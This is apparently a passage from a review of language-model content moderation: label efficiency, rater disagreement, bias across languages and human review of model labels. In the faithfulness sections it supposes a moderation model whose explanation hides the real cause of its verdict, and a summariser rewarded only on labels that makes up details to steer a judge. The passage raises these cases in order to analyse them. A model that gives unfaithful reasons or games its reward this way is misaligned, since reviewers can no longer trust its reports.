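For example, if three attempts give 0.99 and one gives 0.01, the average is 0.745, which shows that the attempts disagree. The team set the threshold so that 90% of flags were right, then measured the share of violations found. Averaging raised that share by up to five percentage points on one task, and more than four attempts brought no further benefit. Each attempt adds to the computation needed to check a post.

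Changing the prompt helped much more on another task. The model made a first decision, answered narrower questions, such as whether the post contained a web address, and then decided again. This raised recall from 5% to 59% at the same 90% precision. Both methods spread the scores out, which makes doubtful posts easier to find.

### Learning from fewer labels

The strongest practical argument for reward training is that it needs few labels. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, models trained by reward on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. This matters because expert labels take time to collect. At Meta, the staff who write the rules label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week.

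One likely reason is that the model could already give the right answer some of the time. On one task, the accuracy of single answers was 72% with fine-tuning alone and 82% with fine-tuning followed by reward training. Much of this gain seems to come from the model choosing more consistently among answers it could already give, which takes less data than learning something new.

The formula for the advantage suggests how to save even more. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the post. With four answers and a reward for the label alone, this happens about 81% of the time on posts the model labels correctly 95% of the time, but only 12.5% of the time on posts it labels correctly half the time. Yang and colleagues therefore skip groups with identical rewards.

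The Meta team tested the idea by having a model answer each training example six times and selecting the 61 examples on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. Training on the examples the model always got right gave only 0.79, although there were about nine times as many of them. Finding the examples on which answers differ requires no labels, so a platform could ask its experts to label only those posts.

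The paper lists 61 disputed examples, 566 easy ones and 76 that the model always got wrong, which add up to 703, but it gives the total as 677. It also gives 601 for the disputed and easy examples together, when the sum is 627. Both totals would be correct with 540 easy examples, so the count of 566 is probably the mistake. More importantly, the paper does not explain why F1 is 0.87 here when the same base model scored 0.61 on the same task with the four-part reward. Training settings may be responsible, since using 1,024 samples per update instead of 128 raised recall at 90% precision from 18% to 81% on that task. The study supports the claim that a few well-chosen labels can be very effective, but its estimate of a hundredfold saving is much less certain.

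Removing human labels is riskier. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* had its best model classify each of 2,000 unlabelled memes repeatedly, and rewarded each answer that agreed with the majority. This helped slightly on Arabic memes. On Hateful Memes, the share of hateful memes the model caught fell from 72.9% to 64.4%, while the share of permitted ones it recognised rose from 87.5% to 92.2%. The model already leaned towards "not hateful", and rewarding its majority answer strengthened that tendency. Overall accuracy hid the change because it fell only from 82.0% to 81.8%.

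### What moderators thought of the reasons

Reasons are useful only if their readers can judge them. Li and colleagues asked five professional moderators to compare explanations from three versions of their model for 170 posts. They rated Hi-Guard's explanation best in 73% of cases. A version trained only on rewards for label and format came first in 15% and last in 53%.

The comparison covered only posts that the models had classified correctly, so the moderators never had to judge an explanation for a wrong verdict, which is when a persuasive explanation does the most damage. "Best of three" is also a relative rating, so it doesn't show how many of the explanations were sound.

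Two of Hi-Guard's published explanations show what such a rating can miss. One concerns studio photographs of children in summer clothes. According to the explanation, tank tops and shorts are not a problem in themselves, and it is "unclear whether any actual risk factors are present". Hi-Guard then recommends caution and labels the post a violation of a rule on children's clothing. Li and colleagues present this as careful reasoning about an ambiguous case, and the label matches the reference label. But the stated reasons don't support that label, and a moderator who took them seriously would send the post for a second opinion.

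The other post shows two girls in a bar, with a caption about sneaking in and claiming to be 20. The correct category is underage drinking. Hi-Guard's reasoning describes the bar and the beer but never mentions the girls' ages or the caption that hints at them. The rule depends on age, so the explanation omits the fact that makes the post a violation.

How well an explanation reads is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of hate speech in English, French and Greek, people rated explanations separately for content and fluency. Explanations of wrong flags scored lower for content but could still read acceptably well. Some explanations also exaggerated how abusive a text was. The lower content scores suggest that readers can detect some mistakes by comparing an explanation with the post, though they would detect fewer if they were in a hurry and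 noticed mainly how smoothly the explanation read.

A correct label is also weak evidence of correct reasoning. *RuleSafe-VL* tested the steps of a decision separately. LlavaGuard, the image-checking model from 2024, was the best model tested at recognising content that a rule covers, with an F1 of 84%. But it scored under 5% at working out how rules relate to one another, and zero on cases where one rule overrides another. Such a model could correctly flag a dealer's puppies without considering the exception for shelters. Larger models did better at relating rules, but the best scored 65%, compared with 87% for human experts.

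### Testing whether a reason is the real one

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its verdict. An explanation can be true and relevant without being faithful. Suppose a model flags the puppy advertisement and gives the price as its reason. A reviewer can check that the caption contains a price, that the rules forbid sales and that nothing in the post mentions a shelter, and can then look for a shelter in the user's profile. These checks help the reviewer decide whether the verdict is right, even if the model reached it in some other way.

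They cannot show that the price caused the verdict. Meta's prompt template includes the account's stated country. If the model had learned that accounts from a certain country often break the rules, it might flag the post because of the country but cite the price in its explanation. The explanation would look sound, so the reviewer would have no reason to suspect this.

The platform would need an experiment to find out. It could change the country, keep everything else the same and run the model again. A different verdict would suggest that the country mattered, even though it was missing from the explanation. The platform could also remove the price to see whether the stated reason has any effect. A test on one post proves little, because a model's answers can vary from run to run and a post may break the rules for two reasons at once. Tests on many posts can reveal influences missing from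 the explanations, but only those that someone thinks to test for.

Researchers have done similar experiments on general reasoning models. In one approach, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut a model's reasoning short or insert mistakes into it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did little to produce it. In another approach, they add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In one such study, by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

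A single percentage for how faithful a model's reasoning is means little without the method used to measure it. *Lie to Me* also cites work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

For moderation, *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) proposes scoring several properties of an explanation separately, including whether the words it quotes from a post really contribute to the verdict and whether its parts are logically consistent. Separate scores are useful because these two faults are detected in different ways. Anyone who reads the explanation of the children's photographs can see that it is inconsistent. An explanation that cites the price when the country determined the verdict would be consistent, and only a test of what caused the verdict would expose it. By contrast, the Qatar study scored explanations by their similarity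 to reference texts, and it states that this does not measure faithfulness.

Another option is to build the system so that the verdict can depend only on text people can read. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, did this at Meta for misleading advertisements, which promise something the linked page does not deliver. One model writes separate summaries of the advertisement and the linked page. A second model reads only these summaries and the rule, then gives the verdict. It never receives the pictures or video, so they can affect the verdict only through the summaries.

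Splitting the work between a summarising model and a judging model made little difference before training. The main measure was F1 for permitted advertisements, because blocking honest advertisers is costly. The untrained pair scored 65%, about the same as a single untrained model. Training the judging model on summaries and invented variations of them raised this to 75%. The team then used GRPO to train the summarising model, with a reward of 1 when the judging model reached the correct label and 0 otherwise. After three rounds, the pair scored 79%, compared with 75% for a single model fine-tuned on labels.

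The last gain could have come from summaries that include more of the relevant details, or from summaries that steer the judge towards the right label with details the advertisement does not contain. The reward is the same in both cases. Ahmed and colleagues describe an optional reward for accurate summaries but set its weight to zero. They considered it enough to combine the label reward with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They report no measurement of the summaries' accuracy.

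The shelter volunteer's post shows how this could go wrong. If most posts with puppies and a price come from dealers, a summary that reads "a breeder offers four puppies for £150 each" will usually lead the judge to the correct label and earn the reward. For her post, the word "breeder" would be made up, but the verdict would follow from the summary, and a reviewer who read only the summary would agree with it. The reviewer could find the mistake only by opening the post and seeing that nothing in it identifies the seller as a breeder.

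## Whose judgement the model is aligned with

A summary that calls a shelter volunteer a breeder is wrong by anyone's standard because it misstates a fact. Other verdicts are harder to assess because people can know all the facts about a post and still disagree about it. A platform that wants its model to reflect human values therefore has to decide whose values to use.

### Three standards for one comment

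People use "alignment" in moderation to mean at least three things. A model can be aligned with the platform's written rules, with the judgement of average raters (the people a platform or researcher asks to label posts), or with the general preferences its developer instilled by training it to be helpful and harmless, before any platform gave it rules.

These standards can give three different answers for the same comment. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, asked native speakers of three Arabic dialects whether YouTube comments were sexist. One Egyptian comment told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three Egyptian raters said this was not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled it sexist, although its prompt contained the raters' definition of sexism. Suppose a platform removes sexist comments but only puts a warning over religious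 advice about women's dress. The comment would get a warning under the platform's rules, be left alone under the raters' judgement, and be removed under GPT-5.6 Terra's.

GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged other comments like this one. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and that two smaller models, trained on the raters' labels, classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, and the raters had unanimously cleared 23 of the 35. GPT-5.6's general training probably caused these errors, but this is unproven. The definition could also explain them, since it covers anything that reinforces stereotypes about women, and a reader could apply that to advice about dress.

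### What a majority vote discards

Researchers usually turn several raters' answers into one reference label by majority vote. Bazaid and Zubiaga kept the individual answers for all 6,731 comments, so their data include the minority answers that a vote would discard.

| Raters who called the comment sexist | Share of comments | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 41.6% | Not sexist |
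| One | 16.1% | Not sexist |
| Two | 18.1% | Sexist |
| All three | 24.3% | Sexist |

More than four in ten of the comments labelled "sexist" had a rater who disagreed, but the label doesn't show that anyone disagreed, or who. Each dialect's panel had two men and one woman, so whenever the men agreed, the woman's answer made no difference to the vote. One Moroccan rater called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. Carelessness probably doesn't explain these differences, because all nine raters scored at least 95% on hidden comments with a clear answer. When they saw a comment a second time, they repeated their first answer 93% of the time on average.

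With a small panel, the label is also partly luck. If 60% of a community would call a post violating, three members chosen at random will reach that verdict by majority with a probability of

$$0.6^3 + 3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If 60% of a community would label a post one way and 40% the other, about 35% of randomly chosen three-person panels would give it the minority's label by majority vote. A panel of 101 people would match the community's majority about 98% of the time, but its label still wouldn't show that 40% of the community disagreed.

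One alternative is to train a model on the share of raters who flagged each comment, so that a two-to-one vote becomes a target of 2/3. When Bazaid and Zubiaga tried this, the smaller models' predictions generally moved closer to the raters' votes on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones. F1 hardly changed. None of the models could reliably identify the comments people would disagree on. The best ranking of disputed above undisputed comments scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and a simple word-frequency model scored about 0.6. A platform therefore can't rely on its model to find contested posts for human review.

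### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement among raters also limits how well any model can match them. Let $p_i$ be the share of raters who call post $i$ violating. A model that answers "violating" agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability $p_i$, and one that answers "permitted" agrees with probability $1-p_i$. The best it can do is choose the more popular answer, so over $n$ posts

$$\text{average agreement} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

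If raters are unanimous on half the posts and split 60 to 40 on the rest, the ceiling is $0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0.6$, or 80%. More training data or a larger model can't raise it as long as the model gives one verdict per post.

Two randomly chosen raters would agree with each other even less often. On a post that splits raters 60–40, both say "violating" with probability 0.36 and both say "permitted" with probability 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. Over all the posts, they agree 76% of the time. A model that predicts the majority label can therefore agree with people more often (80%) than they agree with each other, even if its judgement is no better than any rater's.

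Scores against majority labels can reach 100%, because the ceiling does not apply to them. On the Arabic comments, a model that matched every majority label would agree with a randomly chosen member of the panel 88.6% of the time. It would probably agree less often with new raters from the same communities, because three people can be unanimous by chance, as happens 28% of the time on a post that splits opinion 60–40.

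### Moderators who overrule each other

Moderators, who unlike raters in a study have a stake in the outcome, also disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They call a case disputed if different moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

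They report that one in seven cases was disputed, but this is based on a figure of 13.5%, which is a share of actions. A disputed case involves at least two actions, so at most about 290,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, or one in 13, could have been disputed. The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and most of them discuss politics or other controversial subjects, so the rate may differ elsewhere on Reddit.

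Many of the disputes had little to do with values. When a dispute involved a bot, the bot had typically removed a comment that a person then restored. One filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a ban on transgender topics. Disputes over trolling or harassment are better evidence of real disagreement, because the verdict depends on what the user meant. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting, but trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases with a stated reason, compared with 5% of the undisputed ones.

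Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models each comment with its community's description and rules, and treated the last action in the log as correct. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on disputes between human moderators. Guessing would score about 0.5. They conclude that better models may not be enough for disputed cases, and the ceiling supports this conclusion. But Llama also scored 0.51 on undisputed cases that involved a bot, so things other than disagreement also make cases hard. The models judged each comment without its thread, and almost 40% of the comments were in the logs only because moderators had reviewed the whole thread.

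The last action is also a weak standard of correctness. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the second moderator had on average 51 days more experience. A model that matches the last action is therefore partly matching the decisions of more experienced moderators.

### Do models favour some groups of raters?

If a model's verdicts matched those of white raters or men better than those of other raters, its "average" judgement would be that group's. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested for such differences on four datasets of English comments and emails. All four record raters' gender and education, and three also record race. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the texts using three prompts, producing about 75,000 labels.

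The differences between groups were small. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group rather than another all fell between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed from dataset to dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness, but more with non-white raters in one of the two toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than any demographic trait did, partly because the highest agreement a model can reach falls as raters divide more evenly.

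The study is some evidence that these models did not simply reproduce one group's views. It can't rule out larger differences within its broad categories, because "non-white" combines people who may disagree. It also doesn't test whether a model gives equal treatment to the people who write posts.

### Ten datasets, one label

Combining many human-labelled datasets may not average out the habits of any one group of raters. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten such datasets into a benchmark with two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". SafePhi, a model they trained on this data, had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.74 for Llama Guard.

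The original raters had answered different questions. Some had judged hate speech, some had identified emotions, and some had sorted tweets about protests into peaceful and violent. In the merged data, all 48,823 texts from the emotion dataset are labelled safe, including the angry ones, and 98% of those from a dataset on slurs are labelled unsafe. Giving each text in the training data the more common label from its source dataset, without reading it, would produce an F1 of about 0.81, which is higher than OpenAI's score.

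Some of the labels are also hard to defend. "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" is labelled unsafe, so SafePhi's answer of "safe" counts as an error. On three outside datasets of hateful or offensive posts, SafePhi's F1 was 0.52 or 0.53, while OpenAI's model scored between 0.65 and 0.73. SafePhi had apparently learned the conventions of the merged data, which reflect human judgements but not a general human standard.

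### Equally accurate models that contradict each other

Even when everyone accepts the reference labels, a model's accuracy does not determine how it will treat a particular post. Two models that each mislabel a share $e$ of posts can disagree on up to $2e$ of them, because their errors may fall on different posts. For example, two models with 90% accuracy could disagree on up to one post in five.

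Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how much the verdicts of an earlier generation of text classifiers depended on chance in training. They trained one classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a leading public model. On 34% of the test texts, at least two of these versions gave conflicting verdicts. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

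Those percentages rise with the number of versions, because a text counts even if only one of the 35 differs from the rest. A better measure for a user is how often two versions disagree, which was 8.3% for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second. Replacing one version of the first classifier with an equally good one would therefore change the verdict on about one text in 12. The datasets were deliberately difficult, so ordinary posts would probably cause fewer conflicts. But versions also disagreed on some texts about which the human raters were unanimous, so some of the conflict came from the models and not from disagreement among raters. Conflicts were also more common for texts attacking LGBTQ people (35%) than for those attacking women or men (about 30%).

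Models can also differ consistently in how readily they flag comments. On the Arabic comments from all three dialects, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.80 and AraBERT, one of the smaller trained models, had 0.77. Wrong flags made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6's errors, depending on the dialect, and 42% to 58% of the smaller models'. The smaller models more often missed implied sexism. Among the Moroccan raters, GPT-5.6 agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two who flagged most and 73% with the one who flagged least. A platform that chose between these models by F1 would also, perhaps unknowingly, be choosing between stricter and more lenient raters. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of multimodal moderation, measures this tendency by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of violations missed. A negative result means that the model errs towards flagging too much.

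### Unequal errors across languages and groups

Errors also fall unevenly on the people who write posts and the people whom posts attack. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages, using harmless examples that resembled hate, for instance by quoting it to object to it, and hateful examples that contained no slurs or swear words. The table gives results for two of the newer systems.

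| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems missed the most hate in Hindi, yet Hindi speakers would appear to get the best treatment if a company published only its wrong flags. PolyGuard had the most wrong flags in Arabic and missed more hate there than in any other language but Hindi. A much smaller version of Qwen3Guard missed 15% of the hate in English, 50% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi. The larger version missed less in English but more in Arabic and Hindi.

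These rates come from synthetic examples chosen to be difficult, and the developers built both systems to check requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Small gaps between languages can arise by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 examples in each would still show a gap of about nine percentage points between the best and worst languages. The gaps in missed hate are much larger than chance would produce.

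Real posts show a similar pattern. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in 2022. Automated detection was particularly poor in the non-European languages. It was also worse in English than in several other European languages, so a lack of training data can't be the whole explanation.

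Part of the problem with dialects lies with the raters. Sabadin and colleagues describe earlier research by Sap and others, in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Raters called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. In a later study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate this dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model that matched such raters perfectly would reproduce their bias and still get a perfect accuracy score when tested against their labels.

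Some gaps between groups depend on how researchers build the test. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Eight of its 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test included such examples for only some groups. When the researchers compared identically worded sentences about different groups, the gaps in wrong flags mostly disappeared, but the gaps in missed hate remained. The group's name alone therefore did not cause most of the wrong flags, but people who use these slurs among friends can still lose their posts.

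Evidence for images and video is much thinner. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a multimodal moderation system and found a false-positive rate eight percentage points higher for items of unknown language than for English ones. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items of unknown language and 4 of 46 harmless English items. By the paper's estimate, a test with groups this small would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The audit therefore can't show whether the system treats the two groups equally.

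### What better wording can settle

One response to this disagreement is for platforms to write better rules. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. The group that gave its own opinion agreed 74% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.20. The group with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group received only a short definition and did no better than the first, with a kappa of 0.15.

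Detailed rules can therefore raise the ceiling for a model as well. If $A$ is the average agreement between pairs of raters in a large group, the ceiling lies between $A$ and

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is at the upper end of its range when raters split in the same proportion on every post. If the experiment's percentages measure agreement between pairs of raters, the guidelines raised the ceiling from between 74% and 85% to between 94% and 97%.

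Guidelines don't always work this well. Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters had descriptions of eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that are not sexist, with examples in their own dialect, and they still disagreed on 34% of the comments. The Twitter posts in the experiment came from a collection built around a list of hateful terms, so they may have been easier to cover with rules than implied sexism is.

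The other reply is that some disagreement is about values, which no wording can settle, although a sufficiently specific rule can settle almost any label. The rule "Religious advice about women's dress is allowed" would determine the label for the comment about the hijab, and raters who dislike the rule could still apply it consistently. Their agreement would show that the rule is clear, but the people who write the rules would still argue over whether religious advice can be sexist.

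A platform can at least make that choice openly. Jury learning, a method that Bazaid and Zubiaga describe, models each rater separately and bases the verdict on an explicitly chosen panel. For the comment about the hijab, the platform would have to say whether the panel should consist of Egyptian Muslims, women of any background or a cross-section of its users.

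## Labels written by a model and checked by people

A platform that has chosen whose judgement its model should follow still needs those people to label thousands of posts. *AI vs. Human Moderators* identifies the shortage of good labelled data as a major obstacle to AI moderation. Pre-labelling reduces the work, because people only have to confirm or change the labels a model proposes. The checked labels then become the reference labels for training, testing or both.

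Having people check a model's labels works only if they judge a post about as well when they can see the proposed label as when they can't. If they accept nearly every label the model proposes, their checking adds little.

### Dividing the work

The most thorough arrangement is to have a person check every label. For *DreamRealm* (2026), a project on hallucinations in vision-language models, 12 professional annotators judged whether edited images supported the answers proposed for them. Each annotator checked 500 items an hour, or about one every seven seconds, for less than one US cent each. They discarded items they were unsure about, and reviewers then checked related images together in a second round. Checking moderation labels would probably take longer, because a reviewer has to apply rules and exceptions as well as look at the picture.

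Checking a sample of labels takes less work than checking every label. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study that labelled texts for emotions, two people checked a language model's labels on 200 text fragments. Checking a sample can show how often a model errs, but errors outside the sample remain uncorrected.

People can also review only the cases on which models disagree. For *RuleSafe-VL*, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every combination of image and text twice, and experts reviewed a case if any of the four answers differed. The experts reviewed 1,161 cases and revised or resolved the labels in 440. They also audited 300 randomly chosen cases on which all four answers agreed, in case both models had made the same mistake.

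Pre-labelling appeals to platforms because it can help experts with limited time cover more content. If people review only disputed cases, they also spend less time looking at graphic material.

### The MIT experiment

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions affect people's labels. The MIT researchers recruited 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The texts came from recorded community conversations, not from content moderation. The main set was 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York about COVID-19 vaccination and local support. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and could apply several to one excerpt.

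A control group worked without suggestions. Other groups received GPT-4's suggestions in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that it came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the answer form. The team repeated the plain-list test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

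Suggestions did not save time:

| Texts | Suggestions | Average seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, plain list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted on the form | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama 3.1, plain list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, plain list | 84.4 |

The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful each set of suggestions was, which may explain the extra seconds. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down, but it doesn't support the expectation that they save time.

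However, all three assisted groups working on the New York texts reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. Their performance on simple comprehension checks did not change significantly.

Their labels changed a great deal. The next table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the New York annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

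| Agreement required | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The highlighted labels had the strongest effect on unanimous agreement. Much of the agreement among annotators, which researchers normally treat as a sign of reliable labels, came from giving everyone the same hint.

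Some labels became far more common with suggestions. The majority found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions, which made it one of the rarest labels, and in 19 with GPT-4's plain list. A platform that used such labels to estimate how common a rare violation is could get a figure nearly five times as high, even if its posts hadn't changed.

The suggestions also raised the models' test scores, even though the models' answers stayed the same. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 and Llama's was 0.44 when measured against the majority label from people who had not seen suggestions. Both scores rose to 0.79 when each model was measured against people who had seen its own suggestions.

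The experiment can't show which set of labels was better. With 20 labels to consider, people may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion could remind them. Some of the 15 extra excerpts about data may have deserved the label. But the experiment does show that suggestions influenced people, so the assisted labels are unsuitable for an independent test of the model.

The size of the effect may differ in moderation. These annotators were not specialists, agreement on the labels was low to moderate even before the experiment, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. A model's suggestion would probably influence people less when they judge whether a post offers a live animal for sale than when they judge whether a comment is demeaning.

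### Two wordings of one rule

Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to direct people's attention to the posts where it would matter most. To label the training data for CoPE, their text classifier, they developed a procedure called binocular labelling:

1. Someone writes a rule, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same texts once under each wording.
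3. People review only the texts with two different labels and keep the label that better fits the original rule.
4. They clarify the original rule in light of those cases and repeat the process.

The team stopped when the two sets of labels agreed at an F1 above 0.9, then made a final round of corrections to texts whose labels still differed.

Suppose the original rule is "Users may not sell live animals" and the rewritten one is "Members must not offer living creatures for money". A post offers a kitten "free to a good home" but asks for a donation. If the tool permits the post under the original rule and flags it under the rewritten one, a reviewer can see that the rule needs to say whether a donation counts as payment. The method helps people find such gaps early and spares them from labelling thousands of obvious cases.

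The F1 of 0.9 measures agreement between two passes of the same tool, not accuracy. If the tool makes the same mistake under both wordings, the labels match and no reviewer looks at the text.

The number of these hidden errors can be large. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of texts that the tool labels wrongly under the two wordings, and $m$ the share on which its labels differ. With only two possible labels, exactly one is wrong whenever they differ, so the share that is wrong under both wordings is

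$$s = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - m}{2}$$

Suppose the tool flags 200 of 1,000 texts under each wording, and 182 of these are the same texts. The F1 is 0.91, and people have 36 mismatches to review. If the tool is wrong about 50 texts under each wording, it is wrong about the same 32 texts both times. Those 32 errors would remain even if reviewers corrected every mismatch. If the tool's errors under the two wordings were independent, people would have about 95 mismatches to review, and only two or three errors would go unreviewed. So for a given error rate, closer agreement between the wordings leaves more errors unchecked.

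Shared errors are likely because rewording a rule does not remove a model's general tendencies. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six labelling tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others applied them too often. A model that tends to avoid the label "hateful" could avoid it under either wording. Using models from two companies, as in *RuleSafe-VL*, should help, but different models can still share mistakes. In the MIT experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, higher than either model's F1 against unassisted people. This kind of workflow therefore needs an audit of the cases on which models agree.

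### How many errors remain

When people review every label, the result depends on three rates. Let $e$ be the share of posts the model labels wrongly, $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and $f$ the share of correct labels they spoil by changing them. Uncorrected mistakes make up $e(1-c)$ of all posts, and newly introduced mistakes make up $(1-e)f$. The share of wrong labels after review is

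$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose the model mislabels 10% of posts, and reviewers correct 60% of its errors but wrongly change 2% of its correct labels. Out of 1,000 posts, the model mislabels 100. Reviewers correct 60 of these, which leaves 40, and add 18 new errors by changing correct labels. The final set has 58 errors, or 5.8%, so review reduces the number of errors by less than half.

Review can make labels worse. It helps only if $ec$ is greater than $(1-e)f$, which with these reviewers requires a model error rate above about 3.2%. The system in the first worked example, with 1% prevalence, was wrong about only 1.1% of all posts, so having the same reviewers check every post would raise the error rate to 2.4%. But 52% of that system's flags were wrong. Reviewing only the flagged posts would cut the error rate among them to about 22%, though the missed violations would remain.

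The share of labels that reviewers change is a poor measure of their work because it combines corrections with new mistakes. That share is $ec + (1-e)f$, or 7.8% in the example. It would also be 7.8% if the model were wrong 20% of the time and reviewers caught 35% of its errors and wrongly changed 1% of its correct labels, but the final error rate would then be 13.8% instead of 5.8%.

### What reviewers catch

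Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured these rates by planting errors. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as the work of an AI system, but they had chosen the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of altered or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to spot. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that required specialist knowledge to recognise.

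Many mistakes in moderation resemble the errors that people caught least often. A reviewer can easily reject a label that calls a cat a dog, but will find it harder to notice that an exception deep in the rules permits a post. If reviewers caught 31% of the model's errors instead of 60%, the final error rate in the example would be 8.7%, only slightly below the model's original 10%.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was similar to that of the others (68% compared with 66%). A moderation tool that requires an explanation only from reviewers who disagree with the model would create the same incentive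 to accept its label. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them.

Every group in the experiment received suggestions, so people may have missed some errors because the tables were difficult rather than because they trusted the supposed AI.

People checking image labels can also misdirect their attention. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Without guidance, people were least likely to adjust the boxes for which the model's estimate of position was most uncertain, and they spent more of their effort on boxes that were already well placed.

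Half of the participants saw boxes with coloured borders, from blue for certain to red for uncertain, and the colours reversed the pattern. Quality, measured by overlap with carefully redrawn boxes, was 86.9% before review, 88.3% after ordinary review and 89.0% after review with colours. The colours also cut the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the improvement in quality.

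Both gains were small, and deciding where a car ends is easier than deciding whether a meme is hateful. People who saw coloured borders also adjusted fewer of the boxes the model was certain about, so moderators using this method would probably give the model's confident mistakes less attention. Reasoning models often give scores close to 0 or 1 even when their verdicts are unreliable, so a colour based on the score could mislead moderators.

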